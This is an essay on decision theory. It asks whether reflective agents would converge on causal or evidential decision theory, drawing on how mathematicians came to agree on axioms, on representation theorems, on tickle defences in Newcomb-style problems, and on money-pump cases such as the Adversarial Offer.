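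Agents choosing a decision theory also face a difficulty of their own, because how to reflect is itself a decision. Suppose that after the predictor has filled the boxes, someone offers a causalist a free course that would turn her into a one-boxer. By CDT, taking the course would cost her $1,000, so she declines. An evidentialist offered a course that would turn her into a two-boxer also declines, because by EDT two-boxing is worth $979,000 less than one-boxing. Each turns down the reflection that would change her mind, unless she already gives enough weight to the possibility that her theory is wrong.

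## What agreement on mathematical axioms suggests

Mathematicians disagree much less than moral philosophers do, largely because they can check one another's proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that in November 2026 mathematicians were racing to verify an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about prime numbers, when a human proof also appeared. Anyone with enough training can follow such a proof step by step, whatever their values.

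A proof shows only what follows from axioms, the statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Decision theorists already agree about what follows from their own starting points. A causalist and an evidentialist can work out equally well what evidential decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem, and they still disagree about whether to follow it. How mathematicians come to agree on axioms and definitions is therefore a more useful comparison than how they agree on proofs.

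### Two cases of agreement

In the 1930s, logicians wanted to define which functions a person could compute by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church's definition used a notation for building functions out of other functions, Kurt Gödel's used systems of equations, and Alan Turing's used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that these different definitions cover exactly the same functions.

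The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions anyone could compute by following rules. Nobody can prove it in the ordinary way, because "following rules" is an informal idea, but nearly all logicians accept it. The equivalence proofs helped persuade them, and so did Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating on paper. That analysis convinced Gödel, who had found Church's definition unconvincing.

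Mathematicians also broadly accept ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for sets together with the axiom of choice. Almost all of ordinary mathematics follows from them. Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, shows that these axioms did not win acceptance simply because they were obvious. It once seemed self-evident that every property determines a set, but this turned out to be false. The axiom of choice caused an international uproar. It states that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a way to pick one member from each, even when the collection is infinite and nobody can state a rule for picking.

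Ernst Zermelo used the axiom of choice in a proof in 1904, and he published his list of axioms in 1908 largely to secure that proof. He argued that science needed the axiom and that mathematicians had long used it without noticing, which suggested that they found it self-evident. Three of its French critics had unconsciously relied on it in their own work. Maddy calls support from an axiom's self-evidence intrinsic and support from its consequences extrinsic. She finds that mathematicians have offered extrinsic reasons for even the most obvious axiom of ZFC.

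Mathematicians who did not find an axiom obvious could still accept it for what they could prove with it, which is encouraging for convergence. But this method worked because mathematicians largely agreed about which results they wanted. Causalists and evidentialists don't agree about the results they want from a decision theory, such as whether it should advise leaving $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does.

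### The continuum hypothesis

Even in mathematics, agreement on axioms has limits. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that, although there are infinitely many whole numbers, there are even more real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line. The continuum hypothesis (CH) states that no set of real numbers has a size in between. In 1938 Gödel described a universe of sets in which CH and the axioms of ZFC, the standard theory of sets, are true. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented forcing, a method of extending one universe of sets to make another, and used it to make CH false while keeping the axioms true. Gödel's result means that nobody can refute CH from the axioms, and Cohen's means that nobody can prove it from them, provided the axioms are consistent.

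Gödel concluded that mathematicians needed more axioms and could, if necessary, justify them by their consequences. He proposed axioms asserting that certain enormous infinite sets exist, and conjectured that these "large cardinal" axioms would settle CH. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, they did settle, in a precise sense, all questions less complex than CH. But later results, beginning with those of Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay, showed that the axioms cannot settle CH itself.

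W. Hugh Woodin has looked for an axiom that could settle the continuum hypothesis (CH). He first argued against CH by showing that, if a certain conjecture is true, CH is false according to every theory that describes the relevant part of the universe of sets well enough and gives answers that forcing can't change. There may be a parallel case for CH at a different level of the universe, but it also depends on a conjecture. Woodin later came to favor CH, and he now hopes to find a single axiom, Ultimate L, that would make CH true and settle almost everything else ZFC leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several candidates for an axiom of this kind, and at least one would make CH false, so mathematicians would still need a reason to prefer one of them.

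Woodin's programme also assumes that the sets definable in a certain way closely resemble the whole universe of sets. Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) describes two new kinds of infinity that, if consistent with ZFC, may show that they don't. Woodin urged caution and still expects the resemblance to hold. *HOD-supercompactness and the optimality of Woodin's HOD dichotomy* (Jakob, Kaplan and Poveda, 2026) refuted another of Woodin's conjectures about these sets, but the main one is still open.

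Joel David Hamkins thinks the search for a decisive axiom is a mistake. *The set-theoretic multiverse* (Hamkins 2011) argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that CH is true in some and false in others. On this view CH is already settled, because mathematicians know in detail how it behaves across the universes. *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (Hamkins 2012) argues that if a new principle implied CH was false, set theorists could not accept it as obviously true, because they have worked in universes where CH is true and found nothing wrong with them.

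Something similar happens in decision theory. Philosophers who have worked through many cases from both sides understand why one-boxing and two-boxing can each seem reasonable. Causalists have defended two-boxing on the principle that it is never rational to choose an act when another would turn out better no matter what the facts outside the agent's control are. Evidentialists, who are confident that one-boxing is rational, treat Newcomb's problem as a counterexample to that principle.

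The order of discoveries may also affect which axioms seem obvious. In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2024) imagines that Newton and Leibniz had based calculus on a second number system, which includes infinitely small numbers. Mathematicians would later have wanted to show that there was only one such system, as they did for the real numbers. Given ZFC and CH, there is exactly one smallest system of the required kind, but there are several if CH is false. So they might have adopted CH as an axiom, come to find it natural, and regarded the universes that Cohen discovered as bizarre. Hamkins acknowledges that another theorem picks out a unique system without CH, so these mathematicians might have found that they didn't need it.

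The imagined mathematicians eventually learn the same theorems as real ones but still think differently about the continuum hypothesis. Similar historical accidents may have shaped decision theory. The best-known theorem in favour of maximising expected utility appeared fifteen years before the first published discussion of Newcomb's problem, and people who had always lived among accurate predictors of their choices might have started with different principles.

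Comparisons with mathematics depend on which part of mathematics is meant. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, defends pluralism about most mathematical structures but makes an exception for arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares compared decision theory to arithmetic, the area where even Clarke-Doane expects a single answer.

### The axioms behind expected utility

Decision theorists also have axioms, which constrain an agent's preferences. Representation theorems derive the rule of maximising expected utility from these axioms, and *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls the theorems the most compelling arguments for that rule. The theorems differ in what the agent ranks, and this difference matters a great deal for Newcomb's problem.

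Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 uses states of the world, outcomes, and acts that lead to an outcome in each state. In words, its main axioms are:

1. The agent can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, she ignores those states when comparing the acts. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
3. If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it whatever event it depends on.
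4. Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
5. She is not indifferent between all outcomes.
6. If she prefers one act to another, a small enough chance of any other outcome, however good or bad, will not reverse her preference.

A seventh axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent who satisfies all seven chooses as if she maximised expected utility, using a single probability for each state that stays the same whatever she does.

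The axioms leave open how to divide the world into states. If the states in Newcomb's problem are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each, so an agent who satisfies the axioms takes both boxes. But she could divide the possibilities differently:

| | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
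| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. An evidentialist can accept these states, because the predictor is 99% likely to be right whichever act the agent chooses. A causalist rejects them, because the agent's act helps to determine whether the predictor is right. For example, if the box is already full, one-boxing makes the prediction correct and two-boxing makes it wrong. Despite disagreeing about the states, both can accept all of Savage's axioms.

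Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem of choosing states by using a theorem of Ethan Bolker's. Here the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about her own acts, by how much she would welcome learning that they were true. Her ranking must again be complete and transitive. If she prefers A to B and they can't both be true, she must rank "A or B" between them. A third axiom applies when she finds A and B equally welcome and, for some less welcome C, also finds "A or C" and "B or C" equally welcome. This indicates that she thinks A and B equally probable, and the axiom requires the same result with any other C. Two more technical axioms require that there be enough propositions to rank and that the ranking have no sudden jumps.

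Anyone who meets these conditions ranks propositions as if by the formula for V, so if she also chooses the act she ranks highest, she follows EDT. But a causalist can accept all the axioms as an account of which news to welcome, and still deny that she should choose acts by how welcome the news of them would be.

Joyce's theorem of 1999 shows most clearly where the two theories part. The agent now ranks propositions on the supposition that other propositions are true. The axioms are similar to Jeffrey and Bolker's, with additional ones about which propositions she finds more probable on each supposition. An agent who satisfies them values an act by

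value of a = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

There are at least two ways to suppose something. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, since somebody shot him. But if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, perhaps nobody would have. In the first case we add the supposition to what we know about the actual world, and in the second we imagine a world in which events went differently. If an agent supposes in the first way that she one-boxes, she assigns a 99% probability to the box being full, and the formula yields EDT. If she supposes it in the second way, the probability doesn't change, and the formula yields CDT. The axioms apply to both kinds of supposition, and she can satisfy them without deciding which kind to use when she chooses.

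*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) also provides a common framework, in which the main claims of Savage, Jeffrey and others are special cases. Such frameworks can show theorists exactly what they disagree about, but they don't give either side a reason to change its view.

### Rejecting an axiom

A representation theorem can persuade only someone who accepts its axioms, and every such theorem has axioms that some philosophers reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many deny that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options, though most decision theorists think she should be able to fill the gaps in her ranking coherently. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) gives the example of someone who finds life in the army and life in the priesthood too different to compare overall.

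The sure-thing principle is controversial because of a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. An agent holds one randomly drawn ticket from a lottery of a hundred. She chooses first between options A and B, then between options C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
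| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain, but they also prefer D to C. Tickets 12–100 make no difference to either choice, and on the other tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

Savage admitted that he had at first chosen A and D. After drawing up a table like this one, he decided he had made a mistake and switched from D to C. Allais thought A and D were reasonable choices and the axiom was wrong, and Buchak's theory of risk permits those choices. All three could follow the derivation. It shows that the choices conflict with the axiom, so a reflective person has to decide whether she is more confident in the choices or the axiom.

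Some philosophers defend the axioms by arguing that a trader could exploit anyone who violated them. Easwaran instead tries to do without most of them. On the standard view, an agent's probabilities and utilities are just a way to describe her preferences, so they cannot explain what she ought to prefer. Easwaran takes the probabilities and utilities as given and builds preferences from a weak principle about when one act is better than another and some rules about when to be indifferent. This yields all the preferences of ordinary expected utility theory. But it also depends on which rules one accepts, and Easwaran points out that other theorists could build different theories by changing them.

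### Whether rival theories could prove equivalent

The proofs behind the Church–Turing thesis suggest that rival decision theories might turn out to be the same theory in different forms. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, however, argues that since nobody thinks one model of computation is the true one, there is no reason to expect a true decision theory. A commenter replied that computer scientists have a field for proving which models are equivalent and which are more powerful, and expected decision theorists to produce a similar ordering, in which some theories are simply better than others for agents able to use them.

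Computer scientists can produce that ordering because they agree to compare models by the range of functions each can compute. Nobody disputes that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can compute fewer functions than a Turing machine can. Decision theorists have no agreed measure of success by which to rank their theories.

CDT and EDT can't be equivalent in the way Church's and Turing's definitions are, because they give different answers to the same problem. A CDT agent would one-box if she came to believe that her choice affected what was in the box, but changing her beliefs changes the problem she is solving. This matters when interpreting people's choices. Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, show how to work out an agent's causal beliefs from her preferences about interventions in the world, if those preferences satisfy certain axioms.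 An observer who assumed that a one-boxer followed CDT could explain her choice by supposing she believes it affects what is in the box, though she might be an EDT agent with no such belief.

Something closer to the Church–Turing result happened within CDT. Gibbard and Harper, Brian Skyrms and Lewis each proposed a version, and Lewis thought the versions shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. They were all trying to define what it is to choose an act for its effects, just as the logicians of the 1930s were all trying to define what it is to compute by rules. Evidentialists began with a different idea. Independent attempts to define the same idea may well converge, but that gives little reason to expect attempts to define different ideas to do so.

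### Whether pluralism would settle anything

If the theories are not equivalent, one could say that no single one is correct, as Hamkins says of universes of sets. One-boxing would then be rational in one sense and two-boxing in another, and there would be no further dispute to settle.

Clarke-Doane's *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* explains why pluralism works better for mathematics than for deciding what to do. For a pluralist, asking whether the axiom of choice is true is like asking whether parallel lines ever meet. The answer differs between geometries, and a mathematician can study them all. But suppose someone can kill one person to save five, and learns that she ought to do it in one sense of "ought" and ought not to in another. She still has to decide whether to do it, because, as Clarke-Doane puts it, "we can only do one thing."

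She might look for the sense of "ought" that best fits the structure of reality. Clarke-Doane answers that if that sense's special status is just another descriptive fact, it is no more relevant to her decision than the fact that something is brown. If it is a normative fact, there could be rival kinds of special status too, and she would have to choose between those. Another objection is that mathematicians also have to decide which concept of set to use. Clarke-Doane replies that nobody expects mathematical facts to settle that practical question, whereas facts about what we ought to do are mainly supposed to settle what to do.

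*The Normative Pluriverse* criticises Clarke-Doane's version of this challenge but offers an improved one that still threatens an important kind of realism about what we ought to do.

The argument applies to Newcomb's problem. Pluralism would end the dispute over what "rational" means, but an agent who knows that two-boxing is rational in the causal sense and one-boxing in the evidential sense would still have to decide which to do. Clarke-Doane draws the stronger conclusion that no facts, including normative ones, can settle such a question by themselves. If that is right, two agents could agree on every fact about rationality and still make different choices.

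## Whether self-knowledge removes the conflict between the theories

CDT and EDT recommend different acts only when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. If an agent knew herself well enough, her acts might stop being evidence of such things, and the two theories would then recommend the same act. Several philosophers have argued that this happens in Newcomb's problem. If they are right, highly reflective agents could follow different theories and still make the same choices.

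### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The argument is easiest to follow in the Smoking Lesion case, in which a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. Susan should smoke according to CDT, but abstain according to a simple application of EDT.

Now suppose that the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving, and that 80% of people with the craving have the lesion. Susan notices that she has the craving. She should now think there is an 80% chance that she has the lesion, and this figure stays the same whether or not she smokes, because the craving has already given her all the evidence that smoking would have given. With T for the fact that she has the craving:

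P(lesion | smokes & T) = P(lesion | T)

Smoking no longer gives her evidence of a bad outcome, so she should also smoke according to EDT. Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence of EDT, where a tickle is any feeling that reveals the hidden cause.

Agents don't always have a feeling that reveals the hidden cause of their choice, but Ellery Eells argued that rational agents can always rely on knowledge of their own beliefs and desires instead. A rational agent chooses by her beliefs and desires, so a hidden cause can influence her choice only through them. If she knows exactly what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause. The same applies to whatever the predictor detected in Newcomb's problem, so Eells thought that EDT agrees with CDT in recommending two-boxing there.

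*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* supports part of this. It treats an agent's decision theory and her beliefs about the world as variables that cause her act. In its model of the smoking lesion, these two variables fully determine what an EDT or CDT agent does, so the lesion can affect the choices only of people who follow neither theory. But the paper defines EDT by averages over the whole population, and an EDT agent who relies on those averages may still abstain from smoking. The tickle defence requires her instead to use probabilities that reflect what she knows about herself.

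David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that a decision theory should also advise people who don't know their own minds. His concession matters more than his objection for the question of whether ideally reflective agents would agree. But Eells had said little about how an agent acquires her self-knowledge, and acquiring it can change what she expects to do.

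### Deliberation as a process

Brian Skyrms modelled the process in the 1980s, and Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, builds on the model. An EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem starts with some probability that she will take both boxes. She works out which act looks better and becomes more confident that she will choose it. Her new confidence is evidence about the prediction, so she recalculates and adjusts again. What matters at each step is how much her choice would tell her about the opaque box:

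gap = P(full | one box) − P(full | two boxes)

One-boxing looks better when the gap multiplied by $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means a gap above 0.001. To capture Eells's idea, Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. For illustration, suppose the gap is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is her probability of two-boxing, and is 0.98 when she is evenly split.

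| Initial probability of two-boxing | What looks better at first | Final probability of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0% but below 0.03% | two boxes | 0.03% |
| Between 0.03% and 99.97% | one box | 0.03% |
| Above 99.97% | two boxes | 100% |

An undecided agent drifts towards one-boxing until the gap is exactly 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If she drifted any further, two-boxing would look better and she would turn back. She settles there, almost sure of one-boxing but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent who began nearly certain of two-boxing ends up certain of it. So two agents with the same theory, facing the same problem, can end up with different inclinations because they started with different ones.

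Eells replied that an agent in a hurry to decide would not stay undecided. Huttegger objects that being in a hurry is not part of EDT, and that it's unclear why hurrying would lead the agent to take two boxes rather than one.

Huttegger's own solution lets the gap close as the agent learns about herself, whether or not she is becoming surer of her choice. She may lean towards one-boxing at first. Skyrms's agent stops when the acts look equally good, but Huttegger's keeps examining herself. Once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better to her, and she ends up certain to take both boxes. This happens from almost every starting point.

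The result depends heavily on the assumption that the gap closes. At the standard payoffs, the gap has to fall below a tenth of a percentage point, so an agent could know herself extremely well and still one-box. Huttegger accepts that deliberation may not narrow the gap that much if the agent believes the predictor understands her choices better than she does.

### Death in Damascus

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so an agent who no longer sees her choice as evidence will take both boxes. Many problems, such as Death in Damascus, have no option that is better in every case. Gallow's example of the traveller whose destination Death predicts is based on this story. Here Tereza is already in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, assigns survival a value of 10 and subtracts 1 for the journey.

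| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99% of the time, staying has a value of 0.1 on EDT and fleeing has a value of −0.9, so Tereza should stay and avoid the journey. On CDT, the recommendation is unstable, as it was for Gallow's traveller. Some causalists, including James Joyce, think she should deliberate until the two acts look equally good. She is then slightly more likely to stay than to flee, and if she has a suitable random device, she can use it to choose with those odds.

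Khan asks whether Huttegger's process would lead an EDT agent to the same odds, and finds that it generally would not. In Newcomb's problem, the better-looking act depends on the difference between two conditional probabilities, which self-knowledge reduces to zero. In Death in Damascus it depends on their sum. Tereza prefers to stay whenever

P(Death in Aleppo | stay) + P(Death in Aleppo | flee) > 0.9

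With a 99% accurate Death, the sum is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. Khan supposes that, as Tereza learns about herself, the two probabilities approach each other at the same speed. Their sum therefore stays at 1, they meet at 0.5, and she becomes certain that she will stay. If Death were 99% accurate about people who stay but only 80% accurate about people who flee, the sum would be 0.81 and she would become certain that she will flee.

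To reach Joyce's odds, the probabilities would usually have to change unevenly, and at exactly the right speed relative to Tereza's inclination to flee. Khan considers such assumptions forced. Tereza's final beliefs are also strange. She is certain that she will stay and knows that Death predicts people well, yet she thinks he is as likely to be in Aleppo as in Damascus. But not all causalists accept Joyce's answer, so an evidentialist who fails to match it isn't departing from a view that all causalists share.

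### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey proposed changing EDT's rule so that agents choose ratifiable options. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is confident of choosing it. The agent supposes that she has made her decision and asks whether she would do better if she slipped and did something else. If she has decided to one-box, the opaque box is probably full, and taking both by mistake would gain her another $1,000. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, but two-boxing is. In Death in Damascus, neither option is ratifiable.

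Jeffrey had given up the proposal by 1983 because of a prisoner's dilemma suggested by Bas van Fraassen. In this version, anything that made one prisoner act against her decision would probably have the same effect on the other. Even after deciding to confess, she would welcome the news that she was going to stay silent, since her partner would probably stay silent too. Only silence is then ratifiable, although Jeffrey was sure that she should confess.

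In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Jordan Howard Sobel (1986) doubts that this case is plausible, because a stroke that stopped one prisoner from confessing would be unlikely to affect the other. He offers another case. A woman at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She also believes that the screen flashes a message, too briefly for her to notice, when and only when there is popcorn, and that she will almost certainly go for popcorn if and only if the message influences her. Going would be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so under EDT she should go, whereas under CDT she should stay in her seat.

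Suppose she reflects until her choice is no longer evidence of anything. By then she expects to go, and has concluded from this that there is popcorn, so EDT still recommends going. CDT would too, given her new beliefs, but a CDT agent who started with the same evidence would have expected to stay in her seat and remained nearly sure there was no popcorn. After reflecting, the two agents disagree about whether there is popcorn as well as about what to do.

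The tickle defence also fails in XOR Blackmail, the case of the homeowner and the termites. Once the homeowner has the letter, her paying would show there are no termites, however well she knows her own mind. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays, unless she is already so certain of refusing that she can't evaluate paying. Eells's argument was about hidden causes of her choice, but here the connection between paying and having no termites comes from a letter she has read.

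### Predictors who know more than the agent

The conflict also survives if the predictor knows something relevant about the agent that she doesn't. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) shows how this could happen with an ordinary predictor who sorts people into groups. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. He then predicts correctly for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

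If the groups depend on a gene, an agent may not know which group she is in. Her choice is then evidence of her group, and the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing. If she learns that she is in the larger group, and knows the predictor's rule, the chance that the box is full is 13.9% whatever she does. Under both theories, she should then take both boxes. Neal thinks two-boxing is rational even if she doesn't know her group.

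The agent also has private knowledge, such as a clever argument that has just occurred to her. Neal regards this as the main obstacle to creating a real Newcomb problem, because she may decide that the predictor's record doesn't apply to someone like her. But if she has no idea whether people like her are easier or harder to predict, she can still reasonably trust the predictor's overall accuracy.

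Huttegger says that an agent acts with "integrity" when only her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses determine her choice. On this view, EDT and CDT conflict in Newcomb's problem only if the agent thinks she lacks integrity because something hidden from her also influences her choice. But a reflective agent might have good evidence of such an influence.

Where the tickle defence succeeds, evidentialists may lose the million. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* compares what people would win if everyone followed EDT with what they would win if everyone followed CDT. EDT does better if switching everyone to CDT would raise the chance of a two-boxing prediction by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, which is 0.1 percentage points at the standard payoffs. But this comparison assumes that EDT agents one-box. The paper also assumes that theories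 recommending the same choice lead to the same predictions, so evidentialists who two-box would do no better than causalists.

A nearly perfect predictor could reconcile the theories in the opposite direction. Neal argues that such a predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If a simulation of a mind is itself conscious, the agent can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. Suppose she thinks the chances are even and cares only about what the real participant wins. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million. One-boxing therefore has an expected gain of $500,000 and an expected loss of $500, so CDT recommends it, as EDT does.

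### Causation from the agent's standpoint

*“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu, 2018) also favours one-boxing, but does so by rethinking causation. It starts from an example by the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying "Click!". If saying it costs tuppence, the case becomes a Newcomb problem, since the envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, and staying silent saves the money either way.

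Price and Liu ask how a causalist knows that saying "Click!" doesn't cause the absence of a bill. If she says that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why a rule about time should govern rational action even when people who ignore it reliably do better. If she says instead that causes are whatever it makes sense to use as means to an end, she has to know whether saying "Click!" makes sense before she can know what it causes, so she can't use CDT to decide whether to say it.

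Price and Liu prefer to define causes by their use to someone deciding what to do. On that definition, one-boxing can count as causing the million to be there, in which case CDT recommends it. They don't extend this to the smoking lesion, because people who give up smoking to avoid cancer have the lesion as often as smokers do, so abstaining isn't a way to avoid it.

Price and Liu compare causation with chance. If a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails, nobody should bet on heads at even odds. Philosophers disagree about whether the chance of heads is still one half, but not about how to bet. Similarly, Price and Liu think we can say either that one-boxing causes the million or that CDT has exceptions, and that these differ only in wording.

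A causalist can reply that Price and Liu identify effective means by asking who gets rich in the long run, a test she already rejects. Taking the agent's standpoint also does not always favour one-boxing. Frank Ramsey held that a person's present choice is irrelevant to the past from her own standpoint, though it may be evidence about the past for other people. If Ramsey was right, an agent facing Newcomb's problem cannot treat her own choice as evidence about the prediction, so under EDT she should take both boxes.

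## Whether exploitation would drive agents to one theory

Agents who can't persuade each other by argument might still change their minds after losing enough money. If a theory would lead any agent who followed it to pay for things she could have kept for free, she would have a reason to give it up that didn't rest on her intuitions about strange cases. Philosophers have devised ways to exploit followers of both CDT and EDT like this. If only one theory avoided all such exploitation, reflective agents might adopt it whatever they had believed at first.

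### What a sure loss is supposed to show

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. A money pump does the same with a series of trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells an example from the 1950s in which a dean has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because the salary is much higher, so she pays the dean $20 to switch contracts. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, so she pays another $20. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, and she pays a third $20 to switch back. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

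Few people will ever meet such a dean, but the loss matters as a sign that the agent's preferences lead her to something worse, by her own standards, than what she already had. Gustafsson adds that the agent must know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter must not rely on anything she doesn't know, because losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. An agent who foresees all three offers may refuse one, so Gustafsson develops other money pumps that work even against agents with foresight.

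Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to defend the axioms behind expected utility, such as the transitivity of preferences. These arguments can't settle the choice between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), because followers of both theories can accept those axioms. A scheme that exploits followers of only one of the theories has to involve an act that is evidence of something it does not cause.

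Philosophers also disagree about how much a sure loss proves. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) counts an agent as incoherent only if the agent would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims being bet on. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whatever "it rains" means. Traps for CDT and EDT usually depend on the habits of a particular predictor or the rules of a particular experiment, so they may not show incoherence in Mahtani's sense, though they could still show that a theory gives bad advice.

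### The Adversarial Offer

In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer never hands over money she could have kept, so it is not a trap of this kind. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a CDT agent does hand over such money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

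Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so she loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An EDT agent therefore buys nothing.

A CDT agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box is full, and both are full if she predicted no purchase. So the buyer's probabilities must satisfy

P(box 1 is full) + P(box 2 is full) ≥ 1

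At least one box is therefore at least 50% likely to be full. The CDT agent values buying that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, so she buys it. As soon as she pays, she takes her own choice into account, concludes that the box is probably empty, and wishes she had bought the other one.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem gives money away for no obvious reason, whereas this seller makes a profit. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, anyone able to predict CDT agents would have an incentive to set up the offer, so a causalist has more reason to worry about encountering it than about encountering Newcomb's problem.

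The buyer still loses only on average, and causalists and evidentialists disagree about how to calculate that average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But a CDT agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday, and it can't bind itself not to. It treats its future choice like a stranger's, expects that choice to cost it $0.25, and pays $0.20 to prevent it.

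An agent who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday, so any fault lies in what CDT recommends on Tuesday. The seller needs no information that the buyer lacks, since a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over closed.

### How causalists can reply

The seller needs very little accuracy, which makes it harder for a causalist to object that no one can predict her well enough. A seller who is right 55% of the time could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT would still expect a gain of at least $0.05 from buying one of them, and the buyer would lose 5.5 cents on average. People are at least that predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program had won 61% more rounds than it lost after about 2.2 million rounds. Anyone with a copy of a deterministic computer program can predict it perfectly, so a causalist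 who insists that CDT agents can't be predicted would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which would be odd.

Tossing a coin would help if the seller couldn't foresee how it would land. The buyer's box would then be full half the time, and she would gain $0.50 on average. However, CDT never requires her to toss the coin, because under CDT a toss is at best as good as buying the box that looks better. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and she loses money. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes after seeing one. Tossing a coin would then cause the buyer to lose her dollar, so under CDT she should choose a box without tossing.

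Requiring ratifiability doesn't help the buyer either. If she is confident of taking one box, the other looks better, and if she is confident of taking neither, both look full, so none of the three options is ratifiable. Choosing at random would be ratifiable, unless the seller could foresee this and leave both boxes empty.

Causalists could reply that agents often disagree with their later selves, and that this need not be irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that EDT agents do this too. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before she looks into the boxes, but after looking she takes both. She changes her evaluation because she has seen what the boxes contain. Nothing relevant happens to the CDT agent between Monday and Tuesday, and she changes her evaluation only because Tuesday's choice has become her present one.

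Some repairs keep most of CDT. For example, the buyer could follow the plan she would have committed to on Monday if she could. She would then refuse to pay the $0.20, but she would still buy a box, since the prediction had already been made by Monday. This repair also gives odd results in other cases. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have committed to before her first decision, she one-boxes, because a commitment on Thursday would have shown up in Friday's scan. If she had no decision to make about a peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would two-box.

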